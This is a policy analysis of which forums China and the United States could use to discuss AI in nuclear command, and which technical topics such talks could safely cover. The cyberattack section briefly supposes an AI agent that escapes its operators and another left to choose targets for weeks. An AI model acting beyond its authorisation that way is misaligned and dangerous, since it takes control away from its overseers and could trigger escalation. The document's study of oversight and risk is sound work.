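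Private companies complicate matters further. Governments owned the missiles whose launches they promised to announce, but most developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots, are not governments. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that many such measures will therefore have to involve more than states. A government can't report an AI incident to its rival if the company responsible hasn't first reported it to the government.

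This difference matters less for nuclear warning, because armed forces operate the software even when a contractor writes it. They could agree to exchange notices of missile tests or faults in their own systems without asking a technology company. The difference would matter more if a contractor built the warning software on a commercial model, because the officers who had to explain an error to the other side might not know what data the model was trained on.

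## Which forum would suit China: two countries, the five nuclear powers or the United Nations?

China says the United Nations should be the main place to discuss military AI, but it made its only explicit promise about AI and nuclear weapons to one country, in a private meeting between presidents. The two are compatible because speeches at the UN require little of Beijing and reach many sympathetic governments, while nobody will discuss the weaknesses of a warning system in public.

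The table compares six forums that could take up AI in nuclear command. Most of the entries are judgments.

| Forum | Members | Secrecy | Expertise | China's influence | Other quarrels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China talks | Two | High | Depends on whom each side sends | One of two equals | Taiwan, chips, missile defence |
| P5 meetings | Five | High | Nuclear diplomats, few AI specialists | Can block a joint text; takes turns as chair | Ukraine, size of arsenals |
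| Non-Proliferation Treaty conferences | About 190 | Low | Diplomats | Can block consensus | Nearly every nuclear dispute |
| UN General Assembly | 193 | Very low | Diplomats | One vote and many friends, but no veto | Nearly every dispute |
| A new expert group | Depends on its mandate | Medium | Potentially high | Strong if the group needs consensus | Fewer at first |
| Military AI summits | States the host invites | Low | Officials, officers, companies | Weak, because hosts lead the drafting | Who writes the rules |

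### Resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in NC3, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Mexico led the drafting. The resolution demands that "human control and oversight" continue over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming this and to tell "relevant forums" how they apply them, voluntarily and without harming national security. It also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026.

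The resolution quotes the sentence that Biden and Xi agreed to in Lima. That sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the resolution's requests cover the whole command system, including warning and communications. The resolution is not legally binding.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, since China abstained along with India and Pakistan. China was the only one of the five nuclear powers that did not vote against the resolution.

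China explained its vote in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). It gave no explanation in the debates of 30 October or 3 November, so it presumably spoke on 31 October, when the committee voted. In a January 2026 analysis for RSIS, Mennesson and Harjani describe China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear-armed states, without quoting it.

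Russia called the resolution premature, saying governments have no agreed definition of AI or human control, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). It also wanted nuclear-armed states to be the main participants in any discussion of the subject. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command. Pakistan complained that the resolution overlooked differences in how much nuclear states disclose.

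China probably shares Pakistan's objection. On 30 October it spoke against a Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament, partly because of its wording on transparency. China argued that openness should vary with the size of a country's forces, its nuclear policy and its security situation, and that each country should decide voluntarily what to reveal. By this reasoning, the request to publish a doctrine would be the hardest part of Mexico's resolution for China to accept. Mexico had made some of the disclosure voluntary, which may help to explain why China abstained instead of voting no, but that is a guess.

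China seems more comfortable with UN discussions of military AI in general. On the same day, the Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold the exchanges on military AI that took place in Geneva in June 2026. The United States and Russia voted against. China neither voted against nor abstained, so it presumably voted in favour.

### What the UN lacks

Resolution 80/23 gave the UN a subject to discuss but did not create a forum for discussing it. Mexico assured the First Committee that it was not proposing any new mechanism or process. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text lacked concrete details on how the follow-up should work, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, calls the resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry and by the divide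 between states with and without nuclear weapons.

If the UN set up such a body, the United States might well stay away. It voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It told the committee that it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". An American absence would give China more influence over the wording. But China would learn nothing about how American officers might react to an ambiguous alert, and learning that is one of its better reasons to hold talks.

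Debates in the First Committee also turn easily to other disputes. The American delegate used a statement on the nuclear resolutions to accuse China of "the largest nuclear weapons buildup since the end of the Cold War". Speaking on the Japanese resolution, China turned from transparency to Japan's conduct in the Second World War because the text mentioned visits to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Delegates seem very unlikely to admit a radar error in that setting.

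The UN and its members took up the subject several times in late 2026. In October the UN launched an initiative on military uses of AI (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). A Mexican diplomat spoke about AI in nuclear weapons systems at a forum in New York (Karim, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). On 4 December, at the end of a conference that the nuclear powers did not attend, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called for nuclear weapons to stay under human control (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, 2026).

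Such appeals keep up public pressure on Beijing and the other nuclear governments but have not yet led them to discuss how their systems work.

### The five nuclear powers

The P5 would, at least in principle, meet Russia's demand that nuclear-armed states take the lead. The five meet in private, know the subject and normally act by agreement, so China could not be outvoted. But the P5 do not include India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. India's absence matters to Beijing because a Chinese warning system has to detect Indian missiles as well as American ones.

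The five nuclear powers do not seem to have published a joint statement on AI in nuclear command. Resolution 80/23 lists one existing promise by China and the United States and another by France and the United Kingdom. Its drafters would surely have included a promise by all five if one existed. The five publish little about their meetings, so they may have discussed AI privately.

The chair of the P5 rotates, and China took it over in August 2024. The United Kingdom usually follows China, and France comes next, so one of those two should hold the chair in late 2026. Both support the wider promise on human control, so they have good reason to put AI on the agenda. China could then have to discuss a formula that others wrote, which it dislikes doing, though it could refuse to agree to it.

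The failure of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026, after failures in 2015 and 2022, makes this route harder. The treaty's members did not agree on any text asking the P5 to work on AI, and the P5 no longer have a near deadline. The P5 tend to produce results when a review conference is approaching and they want to show progress, as they did with both editions of their glossary. If the usual five-year cycle holds, the next conference will be in 2031.

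The mood was already poor before the conference. In April, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), which accused an unnamed country, evidently the United States, of pursuing "absolute strategic advantage", using force wantonly and withdrawing from treaties.

Still, the five can meet whether or not a review conference succeeds. The bigger threat to the P5 as a forum may be the dialogue on nuclear risks that China, Russia and the United States announced in Shenzhen in November 2026. If it goes ahead, China could talk to the two largest nuclear powers without Britain and France, which most strongly support the wider promise, and would have less reason to raise AI in the P5.

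### Would a separate forum work better?

In *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, an August 2024 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Rand (2024) warned diplomats against rushing to bring AI into the P5 or the treaty conferences. States already have serious disputes in these forums, and diplomats could tie AI to any of those disputes. Rand pointed to Russia, which has refused arms control talks because of the war in Ukraine. A state might likewise refuse to discuss AI in nuclear command until its rivals gave up weapons that threaten its second-strike capability, which would stall talks on both subjects.

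A Chinese delegate would raise missile defence and the tracking of mobile launchers as soon as anyone mentioned warning software. A forum that kept those subjects off the agenda would be calmer but might miss what Beijing cares about most.

Rand proposes starting with a dedicated group that includes technical experts and takes up narrow questions, and whose findings would later go to the nuclear forums. It models this group on the UN's group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons, which has met since 2017. The UN group has had limited success. Russia was stalling its talks ahead of a November 2026 deadline, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026). The talks ended with an agreement to hold more talks but no firm commitment, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

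Rand had noted two years earlier that the group could not even agree on definitions, and therefore recommended narrower terms. The comparison is also a little unfair, because governments wanted the group to prepare binding rules, whereas specialists could compare tests of warning software without a treaty. Still, the group shows that the old disputes can continue in a new forum if the same governments sit in it and each can block agreement.

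The more serious objection is that a new forum would have no authority. Russia made this point in 2025 about a UN group of scientific and technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, which is due to first meet in 2027. Russia said it would not take part, and that anything the group wrote without Russian experts would carry no weight in later negotiations. Only Russia and the United States voted against creating the group, but they own most of the world's nuclear weapons. A group on AI in nuclear command would have the same problem if China or the United States stayed out.

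The AI dialogue that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 partly tests both arguments. It is new and separate from nuclear arms control, much as Rand advised, and its authority comes from the two presidents. Neither government tied it to nuclear disputes in the text, but the text also left out nuclear command. Keeping AI separate helped the two governments agree on a forum, perhaps because it let them avoid nuclear command, the hardest subject. Someone would still have to put that subject on the agenda.

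A separate forum cannot fully protect talks from disputes over other issues either. China suspended nuclear talks with the United States over Taiwan in 2024, and it could withdraw its experts from a specialist group just as easily. The better argument for Rand's proposal is that a small technical group attracts little attention, so China would lose less by staying and send a weaker signal by walking out.

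### The military AI summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain are held outside the UN. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña in February 2026. China has endorsed some but not all of the summits' texts, although people often say it has rejected every one.

In The Hague, China endorsed the summit's general "call to action" but did not join a separate declaration on military AI that the United States launched there. The United States later removed that declaration's line on nuclear weapons. In Seoul, China declined to endorse the "blueprint for action", which included a passage on human control over nuclear use. In A Coruña, China and the United States both declined to join the summit's declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military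 AI Responsibility Declaration*.

China does not seem to have given a detailed public reason for any of these refusals. Opposition to human control can't be the main reason, since Xi accepted a narrower promise two months after Seoul. It is more plausible that China objected to the Seoul passage because it followed the wider 2022 formula of the three Western nuclear powers, and to the summits because they compete with the UN, where China wants the rules made. Hostility to American leadership may have played a part in 2023, but it can't explain China's refusal in 2026, since Washington refused too.

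China still attends the summits. Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led its delegation to A Coruña, Spain, and presented China's idea of "human-centered" military AI. His department also handles nuclear weapons, so the summits give foreign officials a chance to meet the Chinese diplomats who work on them, and informal talks in A Coruña may have been more useful than a Chinese signature on the declaration.

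### Taking part without joining

China has options between full membership and staying away. It could attend as an observer, send experts in a personal capacity, submit papers, or join after other nuclear powers have begun the talks.

An observer hears the discussion and sees drafts early without having to agree to anything. This would demand little of Beijing, and it would learn which problems worry other nuclear states. The others would speak less freely in front of a rival that tells them nothing in return. China previously observed the international partnership on disarmament verification but left after the first phase, which is not an encouraging precedent. The hosts of a new group could make it easier for members to speak freely by opening only some sessions to observers, such as those on definitions.

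Experts attending in a personal capacity would have to contribute something, and Beijing could disown whatever they said. Other participants would get real answers but could not tell whether these reflected Chinese policy. India objected to this approach in the debate on the UN verification group, insisting that such work belongs to governmental experts and should proceed by consensus. A Chinese official might well agree, because a scientist abroad without instructions might reveal secrets. Scholars from PLA academies would be a workable compromise, since they are used to speaking abroad and know what they may not say.

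Written submissions would give China the most control. It has already used them for autonomous weapons, and resolution 80/23 invites nuclear states to report on their policies. China could send the UN the Lima sentence as a statement of national policy. This would reveal nothing, and it would extend to everyone a promise China made to one American president. It would not fully satisfy the resolution, which also calls for human oversight of the rest of the command system. The drawback for other states is that a written submission gives them no chance to question China. They could also end up praising China for repeating an existing promise, although repeating it would be useful because Beijing rarely mentions it.

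The last possibility is for other nuclear powers to start without China and let it join later. France, the United Kingdom and the United States could begin with the formula they adopted in 2022, assuming the Trump administration still stands by it. They would not have to wait for Beijing, and China could judge from their early meetings whether the talks were a trap. But they would be sharing their methods without learning anything about Chinese systems. China would also be joining talks whose terms three Western governments had chosen, which it already objects to elsewhere.

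The founders would therefore need to do more than invite China to take an open seat. They could leave their definitions in draft, ask China for written comments and offer it the chair of a working group, as the P5 did with the glossary. They would also have to consider who convenes the forum. China joined the test-ban seismologists, who worked under the negotiating forum in Geneva, but left the verification partnership, which the United States had launched.

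That history favours holding the talks at the UN, but Washington is hostile to UN work on AI. One compromise would be for a small group of nuclear states to meet in private and send its agreed papers to the UN. Washington would not have to accept a UN body, and Beijing could say that the results had gone to the UN, where it thinks they belong.

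## What could technical talks discuss without exposing secrets?

Specialists from China and the United States could discuss a lot about AI in nuclear command without revealing classified facts. Many failures of warning software follow from simple arithmetic or resemble old accidents that both countries have studied. Secrecy becomes a problem when someone asks how well a real system works, and proposed agendas differ in how soon they raise that question.

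### What a person must know and be able to do

Both governments have promised human control, so the easiest next step is to find out what each means by it. Jiang, the Fudan University scholar, wants them to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", according to AsiaOne. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into "operational safeguards".

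A first meeting could follow one hypothetical alert from the sensor to the leader. At each step, both sides would say what a person should know, how much time that person needs and what that person must be able to change. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a UN report on autonomous weapons that offers a starting list. Operators should have enough information, exercise judgement, set limits on the task, change the mission and be able to switch the system off. The list would need adapting, since neither side would want an officer to switch off a warning radar during an alert. It also doesn't cover how much time operators need. Shanahan notes that some nuclear crises allow leaders days or weeks. A standard suited to those crises could be impossible to meet under launch on warning.

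The specialists would even have to define NC3. According to Su and colleagues, the term in China refers mainly to the software and applications of command systems, while the American definition also includes situational awareness, planning and the direction of forces. The two governments could therefore promise to protect each other's "NC3" but mean different equipment.

Neither side would have to disclose more than its published policy, but some governments would object. In talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has called the notion of "meaningful" control inappropriate. Washington prefers the term "judgement" to "control" for conventional weapons, which causes problems with aircraft and missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. Some officials from states without nuclear weapons have said in private that they fear stressing human control will make a human decision to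 use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The two sides could set that worry aside in a bilateral meeting, but not at the UN.

### One real alarm in a hundred

Specialists could next compare how warning systems fail, using public cases such as the American training tape of 1979 and Petrov's false alarm of 1983. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, quoted by AI Safety in China, suggests exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, along with joint or parallel exercises. In a parallel exercise, each team could work through the same invented crisis at home and report only what it chose to. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that AI testing practices are partly public because the technology comes largely from private companies. Governments can therefore cite these practices in an agreement more easily than anything from a secret programme.

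An example with invented numbers shows how much the specialists could discuss. Suppose that a warning system catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 100,000 checks, and that an attack is under way during one check in 10 million. In 10 million checks:

- Real alarms: 1 attack × 0.99 = 0.99
- False alarms: 10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100
- Share of alarms that are real: 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100) = 0.0098, or about 1 per cent

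Although the system catches 99 per cent of attacks, an alarm is almost certainly false, because attacks are so rare that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. An officer who hears the 99 per cent figure may assume that an alarm is almost certainly real. The invented numbers probably exaggerate how often an alarm would be real. At one check a minute, they imply a false alarm about every ten weeks and an attack every 19 years, but no country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another.

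The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Real alarms in 10 million checks | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| The system catches 99.9% of attacks | 1.00 | 100 | 1% |
| It gives a false alarm in one of 1,000,000 checks | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
| A second, equally good sensor must agree, and its errors are unrelated | 0.98 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
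| A second sensor must agree, but one false alarm in 100 fools both | 0.98 | 1 | 50% |
| In a crisis, an attack is under way in one of 100,000 checks | 99 | 100 | 50% |

A sensor that detects more attacks barely helps an officer judge whether an alarm is real. Adding a second sensor helps a great deal, but only if the two don't make the same mistakes. A single AI program that interprets both the radar and the infrared data could introduce an error common to both. Specialists could discuss how to keep the two checks separate without identifying any particular radar.

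The two sides could also discuss what a warning program's confidence score should mean. In a crisis, the same alarm deserves more belief because an attack is more likely, but that likelihood is a political judgment that no sensor can measure. If the program raises its score because of the crisis and the officer then makes the same adjustment, they count the danger twice. The two sides could agree that every score should be reported with the chance of an attack used to calculate it.

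Talks could also cover how to balance false alarms against missed attacks, because a system set to give fewer false alarms will usually miss more attacks. A country with a small arsenal may worry more about missed attacks. Su and colleagues think the fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike could push states to use more AI.

Each side would keep secret its real error rates, its alarm threshold, and the kinds of signal that confuse its system. For shared tests, the two teams could work together to write data for a fictional country with fictional sensors. This collaboration might also address a Chinese objection. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, also quoted by AI Safety in China, supports exchanges on evaluation methods and incident reports but says China would not accept frameworks that the United States alone defined.

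Specialists could also compare how to organise a fail-safe review, in which independent experts look for ways a country's own nuclear systems could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct one that covers AI. Each government would keep its findings secret and share only the method. The organisation also warns that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI, so each delegation would need both kinds of expert.

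### Comparing functions and fears

Saalman proposes that the two countries compare what their AI does, such as predicting when a part will fail or building a picture of nearby forces, rather than their weapons or doctrines. At a first meeting, the two sides could choose a few functions from published reports and discuss where a person would step in. Saalman argues that technical journals, the press and industry reports offer "greater symmetric transparency" than official documents, which come mostly from Washington.

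In theory, this requires no new disclosure, but an engineer who sees a mistaken article about their own country's system has to correct it, let it stand or refuse to comment. Intelligence officers on the other side would study the reaction. The delegations could agree beforehand not to comment on any report's accuracy, but they would still find it hard to limit the talks to harmless functions. For example, software that predicts a missile's path serves both early warning and missile defence, and Beijing would want to discuss missile defence.

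Exchanging and correcting threat assessments, as Chatham House proposed, would reveal more, because each government would show what it fears and perhaps how it gets its information. A first meeting could avoid most of this exposure by using published texts. The Chinese delegation could respond to the Pentagon's public account of China's early-warning system, and the American delegation could respond to Chinese articles on using AI to find mobile launchers.

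The exercise could bring a large benefit if Chinese planners overestimate how well the United States can track their launchers, because that mistake gives them an unnecessary reason to prepare to launch on warning. But they might not believe an American correction, because Washington would want to calm them whether or not their estimate was right. If it was right, American officers would not want to confirm it. Intelligence agencies in both countries would probably object to the exercise, and so might Chinese diplomats who suspect that it would lead to talks about warheads.

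### Cyberattacks and the incident channel

Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang each proposed rules for AI-enabled cyberattacks in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026). According to AsiaOne, Sisson would let only humans start such an attack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously and add protection for energy, finance and health care.

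Both rules seem to let a human order the attack. Kahl's earlier pledge goes further and rules out any AI interference with NC3. Specialists would also need to settle how much a single order can cover, because a commander might approve an operation once and let an AI agent choose its targets for weeks.

The danger is that the victim can't tell whether an incident was accidental or ordered. Su and colleagues cite an earlier dialogue in which Chinese and American experts identified other dangers, including spying on nuclear networks, attacks on systems that serve both civilian and military users, and third parties who want to provoke a conflict.

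Delegates at a first meeting could draft standard messages for the new incident channel. In AsiaOne's account of Jiang's proposal, a government could say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The message might also give the time and the network affected, without saying how the program worked. But a government that warned its rival about an escaped agent would be admitting that it had built the agent, and would invite the rival to search for how it got in.

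Military planners may oppose a ban because they want to be able to disrupt an enemy's command in wartime. As of mid-September 2026, neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals. Experts who doubt the value of a new hotline cite China's record of ignoring calls on the old one.

Jiang also warns that automated cyberattacks could escalate too fast for people to intervene. Because any channel that relies on people could then be too slow, the two sides would need rules that apply before officials make contact. They might agree, for example, that defensive software on nuclear networks may block an intruder but may not strike back without a human order. Su and colleagues suggest as models the American-Soviet agreements of 1972 on incidents at sea and 1989 on dangerous military activities. Both covered how forces behaved without limiting what they owned.

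### A limit on the risk of an accident

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that China and the United States agree on safety goals for nuclear command, similar to those used to regulate nuclear power. In 1986 American regulators set a goal that a reactor should have less than one chance in a million each year of releasing a large amount of radioactive material. As an example for nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in 10 million a year. Each state could choose its own mix of people, AI and older software to meet the goal.

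Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, which starts with one fault and multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails. With invented numbers:

- AI produces false threat data once in ten years: 0.1 a year
- Other systems fail to correct it: 1 in 100
- Officers pass it on without checking the source: 1 in 100
- The leader orders a launch because of it: 1 in 1,000
- Risk of a launch: 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100 million a year

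That is a tenth of the limit, which leaves room for risks from other faults. If the officers come to trust the software and skip the check half the time, the risk rises to one in 2 million a year, five times the limit, even though the same people are still in the loop. This is the best argument for the proposal, because both cases would satisfy a promise of human control.

The result depends on a guess about how officers behave, and Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods are weak on human and organisational factors. Nobody could confirm the result by observation either, because an event with a yearly risk of one in 10 million would probably not happen for millions of years.

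A first meeting could build an event tree for a fictional system and compare how each side estimates the probabilities, without disclosing anything about real forces. A real tree would list a country's safeguards and how often each one fails, and no government would show that to a rival. States might also disagree about the limit on acceptable risk. Saltini and Pan expect that a country that feels strategically weaker may accept more risk in return for faster decisions. They also concede that the risk may be impossible to calculate, or too high even at its lowest. They think trying to calculate it would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a bare promise of human control achieves.

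### Widening and deepening the pledge

According to AI Safety in China, Sun Chenghao proposes that China and the United States bring other nuclear powers into the promise they made in Lima and take it to the UN. The two countries would also add detail to the promise, including red lines that both could accept and frameworks for assessing and controlling risks.

Diplomats could widen the pledge simply by inviting Britain, France and Russia to repeat the Lima sentence, which discloses no secrets. Britain and France already promise more, so they might worry that the narrower sentence would replace their own. Russia would be the more valuable addition. Su and colleagues write that it has taken no clear official position, though the commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical", which leaves Russia a lot of room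 to do so later.

The second part of the plan could eventually reveal more than any other proposal. If one side suggested a red line against AI that drafts strike options, the other would ask whether the first had such software. A first meeting could begin with uses that neither side is thought to want, such as a nuclear-armed vehicle that chooses its own target. Su and colleagues favour an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons while none is believed to be in service. Russia might resist, because it is reportedly developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo.

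### What nobody can check

Suppose both governments promised that an officer would review every warning produced by AI. An engineer could replace the software the day after an inspection without changing anything visible from outside. This is part of what Lin meant by calling such limits unverifiable. Constant access would help, but an inspector who could read the code or feed it test signals would soon learn which signals the software ignores.

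Even complete access to the software would not show whether the officer actually checks its warnings, because that depends on training, workload and what happens to an officer who delays an alert. If an officer has approved the last 500 warnings, it could mean that the software is excellent or that the officer has stopped checking.

An unverified pledge is most believable when the state already wants to keep it. Leaders want to keep control of the launch decision, so a promise not to give it to a machine is believable but changes little. If they plan to launch on warning, they may also want software to do more of the work of assessing the warning. A promise to limit that use would change more, but a rival would have less reason to believe it. Either pledge might still matter inside each government, because an official who opposed a risky system could cite it.

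Other measures, such as launch notices, can prevent misreading without anyone inspecting software. If China tells the United States that it will test a missile on Thursday morning, the United States can check the notice by watching for the launch. In the earlier example, suppose that 90 of the 100 false alarms came from missile tests and space launches, and that notices allowed officers to dismiss all 90. About 9 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real, the same improvement as software that produced a tenth as many false alarms would bring. A country could try to hide an attack behind a notice, but the attack would have to be small enough to look like a test, and a country is unlikely to start a nuclear war that way.

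A 2023 Lawfare article predicted that rules for military AI would come mostly from small groups of states and states acting alone, partly because verification was hard. Notices and standard messages suit that approach because either country could begin sending them without a treaty.

### How talks could do harm

People reveal things by asking questions. A specialist who keeps asking how others deal with space debris hints at a problem in their own country's systems. An officer who explains that nobody would act on an alarm until two kinds of sensor had detected an attack might reassure the other side in peacetime, but would also tell an attacker that disabling one kind could delay the response.

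Sharing American testing methods could also backfire. If they made Chinese warning software more reliable, Beijing might depend on it more and move closer to launch on warning. Washington would have to decide whether it preferred that to a Chinese system that made more mistakes. If China is going to build the system anyway, fewer mistakes are probably better for both countries.

Talks could also give false comfort. Saltini and Pan warn that promises to keep humans in the loop may provide "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states can also keep the risk of an accident below a set limit. Joint tests might do the same if officers questioned a program less because it had passed. The tests would also not cover AI outside the nuclear chain, which Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, still counts among the most serious concerns.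 For example, a tested warning program would offer little protection if a false intelligence report had already convinced a leader to expect an attack.

Some people doubt that the technology matters so much. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that nuclear use will always ultimately depend on decisions about politics and war. On that view, officials might spend years on software while the dispute over Taiwan got worse. This is a fair warning about priorities, but a leader's political decision still depends on whether the leader believes missiles are coming.

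Once both governments have agreed to report accidents through the incident channel, silence after a strange event may look like guilt, even if the Chinese official on duty is only waiting for permission to reply. The two sides could agree in advance not to treat silence in the first few hours as a sign of guilt, but a country preparing to launch on warning would have only minutes to decide.
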